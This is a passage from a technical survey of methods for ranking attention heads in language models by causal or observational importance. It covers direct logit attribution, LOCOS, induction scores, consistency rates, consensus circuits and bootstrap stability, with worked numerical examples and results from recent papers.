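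Kramár and colleagues therefore add a check on the components left over. They patch random subsets of these components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. A missed component with a large effect would shift the average of the subsets that contain it. The comparison gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component the screening missed.

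Exact measurements of some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They measure a small sample exactly, take the median error, and add it to all the unmeasured estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to verify the largest estimates. But adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can't change their signed order, so more accurate scores don't necessarily give a better ranking.

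Zhang and colleagues learned a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. On factual questions, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. On IOI in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the heads they had measured on the earlier prompts were not a representative sample. The corrected scores did not reliably recover more of the true top ten heads. Learning the correction was also projected to save compute only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, Zhang and colleagues found it better to use the compute to verify the largest estimates.

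## Can a head's importance be read without intervening?

Researchers can also score heads without intervening. They run the model normally on each prompt, record what every head does, and rank the heads by where they attend, what they write, or how much their output varies from prompt to prompt. These observational scores need no gradients and usually no second prompt.

### Attention to a chosen token

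The simplest score is the average attention a head gives to the tokens that matter for the task. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, use this general form:

$$M(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{t \in Q_i}\,\sum_{s \in T_i} A_{t,s}$$

As before, $A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$. $T_i$ is the set of target tokens in prompt $i$, and $Q_i$ is the set of positions from which the researcher measures attention. For IOI, the target could be "Mary", and $Q_i$ could contain only the position of the final "to".

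Suppose the target has two tokens and there are two source positions. From the first position, a head gives the target tokens weights of 0.30 and 0.20, and from the second it gives them 0.04 and 0.06. The sums are 0.50 and 0.10, so the head's score is their mean, 0.30. The same head would score 0.10 if attention were measured from the second position alone.

Kadir and Sonntag tested how much such choices matter in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked its heads by attention to the part of an image that a question referred to. The ranking was very repeatable, since two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, while two random sets of 100 would share about nine. Using a different collection of images lowered the median overlap to 84. Changing the type of question, for example from "Find the truck" to one about a numbered panel, lowered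 it to 55, and changing the source positions lowered it to 49.

They then blocked each set's attention to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell on multiple-choice questions about photographs. When the score was computed with questions like "Find the truck" and attention was measured from the words of the question, blocking the selected heads lowered the probability by 0.12 to 0.13. For 250 matched controls, the average drop was close to zero. When the researchers measured attention from the last token of the prompt, blocking the selected heads had no more effect than blocking the controls, and the same was true of the 100 heads that attended most to images overall.

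This seems to be because the model brings in visual information before the last token. Blocking the best set's attention only at the question and answer options caused all the damage, while blocking it only at the last position had no effect. The right source position may depend on the model, since a last-token set did matter in Qwen3.5-9B. An attention score that agrees across two halves of the data measures something stable, but the model may not use what the score measures.

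### The induction score

The induction score applies the same measure to one fixed pattern. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's tool for browsing attention heads, defines the score as a head's average attention on the token pairs that literal copying would use. In "blue fox ran blue fox", an induction head attends from the second "blue" to the first "fox", and from the second "fox" to "ran". If the two weights are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.6.

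An attention weight of 0.6 is more remarkable in a long text than in a short one. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) therefore divides the weight by the share each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. In a sequence of 256 tokens with one target, the even share is about 1/255, so a weight of 0.6 is 153 times that share. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its weight reaches 50 times the even share, or about 0.2 in this example.

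Eleven of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M reached this threshold. When Xu zeroed all eleven, the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated pair of random tokens fell from 3.7% to zero. The model was already poor at this task, but the result was similar in a GPT-2-sized model that started at 16.1%, where removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The induction score misses some heads that induction depends on. In Pythia-1B, Xu removed eight heads that attend to the previous token, none of which was among the three the score had selected. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, because induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

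The induction score also counts only matches between identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It works like an induction head but matches sounds, so the score doesn't track it. In another case, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", apparently because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone looking only at the tokens would have had no reason to choose that "a" as a target.

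### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures what a head writes. The researcher takes the head's output at the last position and computes how much it would add to the logit difference if it went straight to the unembedding:

$$\text{DLA}(h) = \frac{1}{c}\; h_t \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

The vectors $u$ are the unembedding matrix's entries for the two tokens, and $c$ is the factor by which the model rescales the final residual stream on that prompt. Take a model whose vectors have only three numbers:

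- The head's output is $(4, -2, 1)$, and $c = 2$.
- The vector for "Mary" is $(0.8, 0.1, 0.4)$ and the vector for "John" is $(0.2, 0.6, 0.4)$, so their difference is $(0.6, -0.5, 0)$.
- The product is $4 \times 0.6 + (-2) \times (-0.5) = 3.4$. Dividing by 2 gives 1.7 logits in favour of "Mary".

If a researcher zeroed this head and held everything else at its normal value, including $c$, the logit difference would fall by exactly 1.7. Direct logit attribution therefore gives the head's direct effect under zero ablation without an extra run, but the direct effect can differ greatly from the total effect.

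Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) compared direct logit attribution with ablation in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They collected calculations in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and did the rest correctly, and measured how far the written sign's logit exceeded the other sign's. In Qwen-2.5-72B, head 77.44 had the highest direct logit attribution on determinant problems, at 0.36 logits. On 147 further errors, the wrong sign led by 5.19 logits on average. Ablating head 77.44 reduced this lead by 0.17 logits and didn't change the sign in any of the 147 cases.

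This result is not strong evidence against the score, because a contribution of 0.36 is only 7% of the lead. Even a perfectly accurate score would give no reason to expect a different answer. The head ranks first, but that doesn't mean it decides the sign. Most of the push came from MLP blocks. Removing the sign information that five late blocks wrote cut the lead by 2.52. Part of the gap between 0.36 and 0.17 may also come from the method. On this model, Agarwal and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps the constant part of a head's output, and direct logit attribution counts that part as well.

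The direct-contribution score fails more clearly in Phi-4. Head 36.33 directly contributed 2.89 logits on determinants, more than any MLP block in that model, but zeroing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. In Gemma-3-27B, the score instead understated the heads' importance. The late heads contributed almost nothing directly, yet on calculus problems zeroing head 60.5 lowered the lead by 0.45 and zeroing 60.4 raised it by 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the MLP blocks that read these heads' outputs.

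### Logit-contribution scoring

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduces LOCOS, a score that combines attention scores, which leave out what a head writes, with direct logit attribution, which leaves out where the information came from. LOCOS is designed for questions about a long text in which one short passage, the needle, contains the information needed to answer. For example, the needle might connect a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the question might share no words with the needle. For the model to answer "Yuki", a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write something other than those words.

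LOCOS first splits a head's contribution to the correct token $y$ by source position:

$$\phi_{t,s} = A_{t,s}\;\, u_y \cdot W_O W_V\, x_s$$

It then subtracts what an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes on average:

$$S(h) = \sum_{s \in T}\phi_{t,s} \;-\; \frac{|T|}{N_t - |T|}\sum_{s \notin T}\phi_{t,s}$$

$T$ is the needle and $N_t$ is the number of tokens available at that step. The final score averages $S(h)$ over the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token.

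Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. One token in the needle gets an attention weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki". The whole needle contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head's score is the difference between 4.7 and 0.23, which is 4.47. Adding up all positions, as direct logit attribution does, would give 63.0, which doesn't show that needle tokens contribute on average about 20 times as much as the others.

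To test the ranking, they disabled the top heads by giving each one a fixed, average query, so that it could no longer direct its attention according to content. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all its heads intact.

| Heads selected by | Top 5 disabled | Top 50 disabled |
|---|---|---|
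| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Strongest earlier attention-based score | 0.406 | 0.292 |

The earlier score counts how often a head's most-attended token lies in the needle and matches the token the model produces. It works when the answer is a literal copy, but such matches are rare on non-literal questions, where the best head's score dropped to 0.03 from 0.97 on literal ones. Disabling 50 random heads left performance close to normal, and disabling the LOCOS heads had little effect on arithmetic or recall of well-known facts.

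A good part of LOCOS's success comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, not just from measuring what heads write. Gema and colleagues built a version that keeps this comparison but uses only attention weights. Disabling its top 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, about halfway between the results for the earlier metric and LOCOS. The simpler version worked better than LOCOS in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Across six models, though, LOCOS was more reliable.

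The test also concerns the heads as a group. When Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time, the ten with the largest effects included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the top LOCOS heads are causal together, but that the list doesn't show which of them matter individually. Like direct logit attribution, LOCOS captures only a head's direct effect.

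### The spectral participation ratio

The scores so far need a target token or a correct answer. Xu's spectral score needs neither. It measures how many different directions a head's output takes over a set of prompts. Xu stacks the outputs into a matrix with one row per prompt and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, which show how strongly the outputs extend along each of several perpendicular directions. The score is the exponential of an entropy:

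$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

With singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are $p = 0.9$ and $0.1$, and PR is 1.38. If the two values were equal, PR would be 2. A head that writes in the same direction on every prompt has a PR of 1, while a head whose output depends on the content can have a much higher PR. To rank heads, Xu sums $\text{PR} - 1$ over the saved checkpoints of a training run, weighting each checkpoint by the growth in the logarithm of the number of training tokens. This favours heads that keep a high PR for a long time.

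The best result comes from a small model with 128 heads that Xu trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. As the model learned the task, the PR of four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25. Removing these four lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer left it at 85%. Xu found the four without using the correct answers, but the method still used some knowledge of the task, because Xu measured PR on the task's prompts, at the position where the model has to answer.

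Results were weaker elsewhere. In a second training run of the same model, the score selected four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. It missed the four first-layer heads found in the first run, though removing those cut accuracy to 25%. In Pythia-410M, only three of the eleven induction heads were among the top 30 by PR. Many kinds of head have outputs that depend on content, and a high PR doesn't show which kind a head is. Xu therefore treats the score as a general sign of specialisation and follows it with an attention score for the task and an ablation.

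### Heads that encode a pattern and heads that produce the answer

A more demanding observational test is whether a head's output represents what the task is about. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, each presented in three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple choice. For every head, they measured how similar its outputs were on each pair of prompts. The head's concept score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a list with 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for the rest. A head scores high if its outputs group by relation rather than by format.

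They also ranked the heads by activation patching. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared between zero and four of their top 20 heads, although the top heads in both rankings were in similar layers. Patching from one format into another picked out the same causal heads, so keeping the original patching within one format didn't cause the mismatch.

The concept heads' outputs can still influence the model. Opiełka and colleagues added them to the residual stream to make Llama-3.1-70B give the opposite of "salty". The probability of "sweet" rose by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format the outputs came from. The causal heads' outputs from the English format raised "sweet" by 56 points, but those from the multiple-choice format mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. A model can therefore respond to a representation added at high strength,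 even if patching the heads that carry it has little effect on the answer.

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 17 models. The models had to continue abstract sequences, such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. The researchers ranked the heads by patching effect, by concept score, and by how closely their outputs resembled brain recordings of people doing the same task. They tested each ranking by ablation, zeroing more and more heads from the top and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing the same number of random heads.

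| Ranking | Largest extra loss, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Resemblance to brain recordings | 12.8 | 24.5% |

A ranking based on one intervention has an advantage in predicting the result of another. The concept score was still informative, since removing its top heads did more harm than removing random heads in all 17 models. But the random heads did not come from the same layers, so depth may explain some of the difference.

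Pinier and colleagues also found a large group of heads that attend to the symbol that stands out, such as the B in AAABAAA. In five of the eight patterns, that symbol is the answer. An attention score for the answer token would therefore rank these heads highly, but removing them generally did less harm than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 of these heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually brought it below 50%. The heads with large patching effects attended to the same symbol, so attention to the answer could not distinguish the two groups.

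### Choosing a score for a first screen

Gema and colleagues estimate that exact patching of every head takes about a hundred times as much computation as LOCOS. Attribution patching also takes little computation, and it estimates the total effect. It is usually the better first screen for causal importance if a researcher has suitable pairs of prompts and enough memory for gradients. Observational scores are more useful when no suitable pair exists, or when the researcher is looking for a particular kind of head.

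| Score | Reasonable first screen for | Heads it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a chosen token | Heads that may fetch a known item, if the source positions are right | Heads that read information stored at other tokens |
| Induction score | Literal induction heads | Heads that match on meaning or sound, and the previous-token heads they rely on |
| Direct logit attribution | Late heads that write to the output | Heads that act through later components |
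| LOCOS | A group of heads that retrieve an answer from a known passage | Heads that act through later components |
| Participation ratio | Heads whose output depends on content, when the relevant pattern is unknown | Many task-specific heads, especially in larger models |

A looser cutoff reduces the number of missed heads. With the cutoff at 50 times the even share of attention, Xu's induction screen found three heads in Pythia-1B, and removing them left accuracy at 0.25%. With the cutoff at 10 times, it found eleven, and removing them brought accuracy to zero. For a first pass, Xu recommends a cutoff of twice the even share, which leaves 21% to 38% of a model's heads for closer testing.

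## What does a consistency rate measure?

Most of the scores described so far end in an average over prompts. An average doesn't show whether a head helps slightly on every prompt or greatly on a few. To find out, a researcher can set a criterion, check it on each prompt separately, and count the passes. The consistency rate of a head $h$ is the share of the $n$ prompts on which it meets the criterion:

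$$\text{CR}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{h \text{ meets the criterion on prompt } i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A head that passes on 98 of 100 prompts has a consistency rate of 98%.

### Direction or rank

Researchers mainly use two criteria. Under the direction criterion, a head passes if its effect on the prompt has the expected sign. For example, a name mover in IOI passes if ablating it lowers the logit difference at all. Under the top-k criterion, a head passes if it ranks among the first $k$ of all heads by effect on that prompt.

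The same consistency rate means different things under the two criteria because chance produces different rates. A head whose effects are random noise has the expected sign on about half of the prompts. In a model with 144 such heads, the highest rate over 100 prompts would be about 63%, so a rate of 60% is unremarkable for direction. Under the top-k criterion, exactly $k$ heads pass on each prompt, so the average rate for a place in the top 10 of 144 heads is 7%, and a rate of 60% is very high.

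To apply the direction criterion, the researcher must decide which direction to expect from each head before seeing the results. The negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary", so a rate that counts the prompts on which a head raises that logit would be low for them however consistently they act. If the researcher instead picks each head's more common sign after seeing the results, a head with random effects passes on 54 of 100 prompts on average, rather than 50.

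Some heads always pass the top-$k$ criterion, even if none matters alone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on mathematical word problems. They copied head outputs from runs in which the model reasoned step by step into runs in which it answered directly. No single head moved the model meaningfully toward its step-by-step behaviour. They still selected the top $k$ heads for each part of speech in the reasoning text, and patching these heads together did move it. In such an experiment, a head could rank first on every prompt and still have almost no effect alone.

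The consistency rate has no settled name, and papers use different criteria to compute it. *ATTNPO* (2026) uses "step ranking accuracy" for the share of pairs in which a head's score is higher for an essential reasoning step than for a redundant one. The best heads in two models reached 95% and 96%, while most were at or below the 50% expected by chance. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) counts how often each head appears in the top ten. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) computes an "activity rate" from each head's top-$k$ attention. The pattern of active heads was only moderately similar between $k=1$ and $k=2$, but it changed less between $k=2$ and $k=3$. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the criterion, the value of $k$ and the kind of prompt all match.

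### Three heads on 100 prompts

This invented example shows how much a head's consistency rate depends on the criterion. Three heads contribute to the logit difference across 100 prompts. Head A adds 1.2 logits on 98 prompts and nothing on the other two. Head D adds 0.05 logits on 99 prompts and nothing on the other one. Head S adds 4 logits on 40 prompts and subtracts 0.1 on the other 60.

| Head | Share of prompts with a positive effect | Share of prompts with the largest effect of the three | Mean effect |
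|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 58–60% | 1.18 |
| D | 99% | 0–2% | 0.05 |
| S | 40% | 40% | 1.54 |

The figures in the third column are ranges because they depend on the prompts on which A and D fail. Each measure gives a different order: D, A, S by direction; S, A, D by mean effect; and A, S, D by the top-1 criterion.

D's rate is high because the direction criterion counts any effect in the right direction, however small. Requiring a minimum size fixes this. If a head passes only when it adds at least 0.5 logits, the rates become 98% for A, 0% for D and 40% for S. But the researcher then has to choose the minimum, and a head that adds 0.49 logits on every prompt scores zero.

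S's low rate may reflect the choice of prompts more than the head itself. If the 40 prompts on which S helps are all the prompts from one sentence template, S has a rate of 100% on that template and 0% elsewhere. The pooled rate of 40% would then change with the mix of templates, and so would the mean. Before discarding a head like S, a researcher can check whether the prompts on which it helps are mostly of one kind.

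### Intervals and ties

Heads A and D differ by one prompt. The 95% Wilson interval, a common confidence interval for a proportion, is 93.0% to 99.4% for A and 94.6% to 99.8% for D, so we can't tell from these data which head has the higher rate.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough check here, because the researcher tested both heads on the same prompts. A more direct check is to count the prompts on which one head passed and the other failed. There are at most three, and three would split two to one, which is as even as possible, so chance could easily explain the difference. Detecting a true difference between 98% and 99% four times out of five would take about 2,300 prompts.

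The order of the means is also uncertain, except that D's is the lowest. The 95% interval for the mean effect is 1.14 to 1.21 logits for A and 1.14 to 1.94 for S, whose effects vary much more.

Rates near 100% also produce ties. With 100 prompts, a rate of 98% or higher can take only three values. Suppose 20 heads all have a true rate of 99%. About seven would pass on every prompt, another seven would pass on 99, and the rest would pass on 98 or fewer. Luck would determine which group each head fell into, and the tie-breaking rule would determine the order within each group.

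Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much a tie-breaking rule can matter, though their heads tied on a different score. They compared two versions of a model trained to predict the next step of a formal proof, one of them trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. The two versions' top ten heads overlapped much more than their connections did when a fixed rule broke ties, but the overlap between heads fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. A fixed rule, such as taking the head with the lower number, can select the same heads in both versions for reasons unrelated to what the heads do. It can also change how well a ranking appears to recover the known heads.

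All these intervals assume the prompts are independent, which is often untrue. The IOI sentences come from 15 templates, and sentences from one template may behave alike. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual prompts when it computes intervals for head effects. For Llama 3 8B, one of its benchmarks supplied 277 pairs of prompts built from 64 questions. If all pairs that share a question gave the same result, the data would contain only 64 independent observations, and the correct interval would be about twice as wide as one that assumes independence.

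Those 277 pairs also came from a pool of 1,179 candidates, filtered to keep those where the model clearly preferred one answer. Such filters are common in patching experiments because there is little to explain when the model has no clear preference. But a consistency rate on the retained pairs would describe less than a quarter of the original pool.

### What the rate adds to a mean and what it discards

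The rate's main advantage is that no single prompt can affect it much. Suppose one prompt in the example is faulty, and D's measured effect on it is 30 logits instead of 0.05. D's mean rises from 0.05 to 0.35, but its rate stays at 99%.

A head's mean effect can have a narrow confidence interval even when the effect varies widely between prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) patched each head on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the effect across pairs was larger than the size of the mean effect. The means were still precise because the sample was large. With 1,000 pairs, even a head whose standard deviation is twice its mean has a 95% confidence interval that extends only about 12% either side of the mean.

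The standard deviation doesn't determine the consistency rate either. If a head's effects follow a bell curve and their standard deviation equals their mean, they have the same sign as the mean on 84% of prompts. If the effects are never negative, and most are small but a few are large, the standard deviation can be just as large while the rate is close to 100%. Some known heads may well have lower rates than an irrelevant head like D, whose effect is tiny but constant.

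The rate ignores magnitude. A's mean effect is about 24 times D's, yet D has the higher direction rate. The median also resists outliers, and it keeps the size of the effect in logits. It is 1.2 for A, 0.05 for D and −0.1 for S. But unlike the mean, the median doesn't reflect S's large contribution on 40 of the prompts. The rate is most useful when reported with the mean. A large mean with a high rate indicates a head like A, a large mean with a low rate one like S, and a tiny mean with a high rate one like D.

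### Consensus circuits

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use the top-k criterion to build whole circuits. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and Boolean logic. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block, mainly with EAP-IG. They kept the top $K$% of components, 10% in their main results, as the circuit $C_i$ for that prompt. The consensus circuit for the task contains every component $c$ that appears in at least a share $P$ of the prompts' circuits:

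$$S_P = \Big\{c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P\Big\}$$

The quantity they compare with $P$ is the component's consistency rate. A second formula measures how much of an average prompt's circuit the consensus covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose four prompts have the circuits $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$, $\{a,c,e\}$ and $\{a,b,f\}$. Component $a$ has a consistency rate of 100%, $b$ has 75%, $c$ has 50%, and the other three have 25%. At $P = 50\%$ the consensus circuit is $\{a,b,c\}$. It covers all of the first prompt's circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so Reuse@50% is 75%. At $P = 100\%$ only $a$ remains, and Reuse@100% is 33%. Because the circuits are all the same size, Reuse@$P$ is the sum of the consistency rates in the consensus circuit divided by that size, which at $P = 50\%$ gives $(1 + 0.75 +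 0.5)/3 = 0.75$.

Li and Subramani found high reuse for heads and MLP blocks, with a median of 88.6% across models and tasks at $P = 50\%$. If every prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the components, almost none would reach the threshold, and reuse would be close to zero. Stricter thresholds lowered reuse to an average of 60.8% at $P = 85\%$ and 38.5% at $P = 100\%$. Keeping the top 30% of components instead of the top 10% raised the median at $P = 50\%$ to 98.0%, partly because a larger $K$ automatically admits more components on every prompt.

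Individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. When Li and Subramani built circuits from neurons, the median at $P = 50\%$ was only 3.9%, so the highest-scoring neurons mostly differed from prompt to prompt.

We may learn little about heads from the combined figure for heads and MLP blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each of these models has 234 components, only 26 of them MLP blocks, and a circuit contains the top 10%, or 23 components. If MLP blocks always outscored heads, and each prompt's circuit were a random 23 of the 26 blocks, each block would have a consistency rate of about 88%. All 26 would pass the 50% threshold, so reuse would be 100%. High reuse in these models could therefore reflect little more than MLP blocks scoring higher than heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but made up as much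 as 41% of a circuit. A researcher interested in heads needs to rank them separately before counting how often each one reaches the top.

### High reuse without necessity

To test whether the consensus circuits matter, Li and Subramani set all their components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they zeroed a random set of other components with the same number of heads and of MLP blocks. Their measure of necessity is the difference between the two results, relative to the accuracy of the intact model:

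$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

If the intact model scores 90%, zeroing the control leaves 60% and zeroing the circuit leaves 15%, necessity is 0.5.

Necessity was clearly positive for the circuits of heads and MLP blocks in IOI, addition and three sets of multiple-choice questions. It was low for Boolean logic, although reuse was high there too. The same components ranked highest for most Boolean logic prompts, but removing them did little more damage than removing others. Necessity is low when the model can do without the circuit, and also when removing the control set is just as harmful. In either case, the components' high consistency rates were not evidence that the task depended on them in particular.

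Neuron circuits had low reuse but higher necessity than the circuits of heads and MLP blocks. The few neurons that passed the 50% threshold covered only a small part of each prompt's circuit, but removing them did a lot of damage. Raising the threshold to 85% left so few neurons that necessity dropped from about 51 percentage points to between 5 and 19.

High reuse isn't a sign that a model has learned a task, either. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while accuracy stayed around chance for most of training.

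A consistency rate also depends on the method that produced the scores. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a signal from an older attribution technique. Median reuse was again high, at 78.4%, but the two methods disagreed with each other. On the same prompt, the rank correlation between their scores averaged only 0.36. Their consensus circuits had a Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number in at least one of the circuits, of 0.23. At that index, two circuits of 23 components each would share about nine. For comparison, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so a component with a high rate on one task often had a high rate on others.

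### Consistency inside the score

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, make consistency part of the score itself and compare the resulting ranking with the known IOI heads. Their method needs several rewordings of each prompt but no corrupted prompts. For each prompt, they compute how the model's error would change with small changes to its weights, and average this gradient over the rewordings. They then scale each prompt's gradient for a layer's attention heads to length one and take the length of the average:

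$$\text{cons} = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \Big\rVert$$

Here $g_i$ is the layer's gradient for prompt $i$. For two prompts, the result is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. Like a consistency rate, this measure ignores size, because each gradient counts equally whatever its length.

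The head's final score is this number multiplied by the head's share of the main directions that the layer's gradients have in common, adjusted for the number of weights. In GPT-2 small, the top ten heads on IOI were all among the 26 in the published circuit. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two from the circuit on average.

This result supports the combined score, but it doesn't show that consistent heads are causal heads. All heads in a layer receive the same consistency factor, so the factor can move whole layers up or down the ranking, but the order of heads within a layer depends only on the share. To test a consistency rate properly, a researcher would have to compute it for each head and compare the resulting ranking with one based on the heads' mean effects.

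### Stability when the data change

A consistency rate describes how a head behaves from prompt to prompt. Researchers often use the bootstrap to study a separate question, whether a different set of prompts would give the same ranking. They draw many new sets of $n$ prompts from the original $n$, with replacement, and recompute the ranking on each set. A head's selection frequency is the share of these sets in which it ranks in the top $k$.

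In the worked example, S has the highest mean in about 96% of resamples, even though it helps on only 40% of prompts. D helps on 99% of prompts but never has the highest mean. Selection frequency depends on the score the researcher used for the ranking, and it shows only whether a different random choice of prompts could have changed the result.

Rankings by mean effect can be very stable in this sense. In the copying experiment of *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the effects of all 144 heads, measured on two separate sets of data, had a rank correlation of 0.974.

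In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found similar stability in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They scored each of its 784 heads by how much more ablation reduced performance on olympiad-style problems than on simple arithmetic, then repeated the scan with three resampled sets of problems. Forty-seven heads appeared in every selection, and the average Jaccard index between two selections was 0.91. The term "bootstrap" in their summary suggests that the resamples came from the same 50 olympiad-style problems. If so, the sets had many problems in common, and agreement on entirely new problems could be lower.

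Results are less stable for heads with small effects. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patched 42 parts of a model with outputs from other prompts and varied only which prompts it paired together. Four random pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 statistically significant parts, and 14 parts were significant in all four. Ten of the twelve unstable results were single heads in layer 39, with estimated effects between 0.001 and 0.005 in size. Results for whole layers and for the residual stream were stable. The paper applied a standard correction for multiple testing within each pairing, but that correction doesn't account for the choice of pairing.

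Even the sign of an effect can depend on the sample. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) computed EAP-IG scores for the connections between components on ten samples of data. The score was positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of connections on IOI in GPT-2 small, and for 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. A researcher who uses only one sample could classify these connections as helpful when another sample would make them look harmful.

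Nikankin and colleagues try to remove such connections with a bootstrap filter. They compute each connection's score on $\tau = 10$ resamples, take the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and keep the connection if the interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a threshold. This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval too narrow. With ten resamples and a threshold of zero, a connection can pass even if about 27% of resamples would give it the opposite sign. With 100 resamples, that share rises to about 42%. The selection frequency of each sign would be a simpler filter, and its meaning wouldn't change with the number of resamples.

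On the validation data, the filter improved scores for all six combinations of model and task on a measure that rewards circuits for performing the task well. It worsened scores for four of the six on a measure of how closely a circuit matches the full model, including the parts that hurt performance. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, the distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Removing connections with unstable signs can take away something that the full model uses, even if those connections are noisy.

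### Stability across training runs

Varying the prompts or resamples leaves the model unchanged, but training the same architecture again from a different random starting point, or seed, can produce different heads. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so head 6 of layer 9 need not end up with the same role in every run. Researchers therefore have to decide which heads correspond before they can compare two runs.

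Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, match heads across training runs by their attention patterns. They trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for most variants and 5 for those the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of each other run whose attention weights were most similar over a set of prompts. They then averaged these similarities over the other runs. A value of 1 means every run contains a head with the same pattern.

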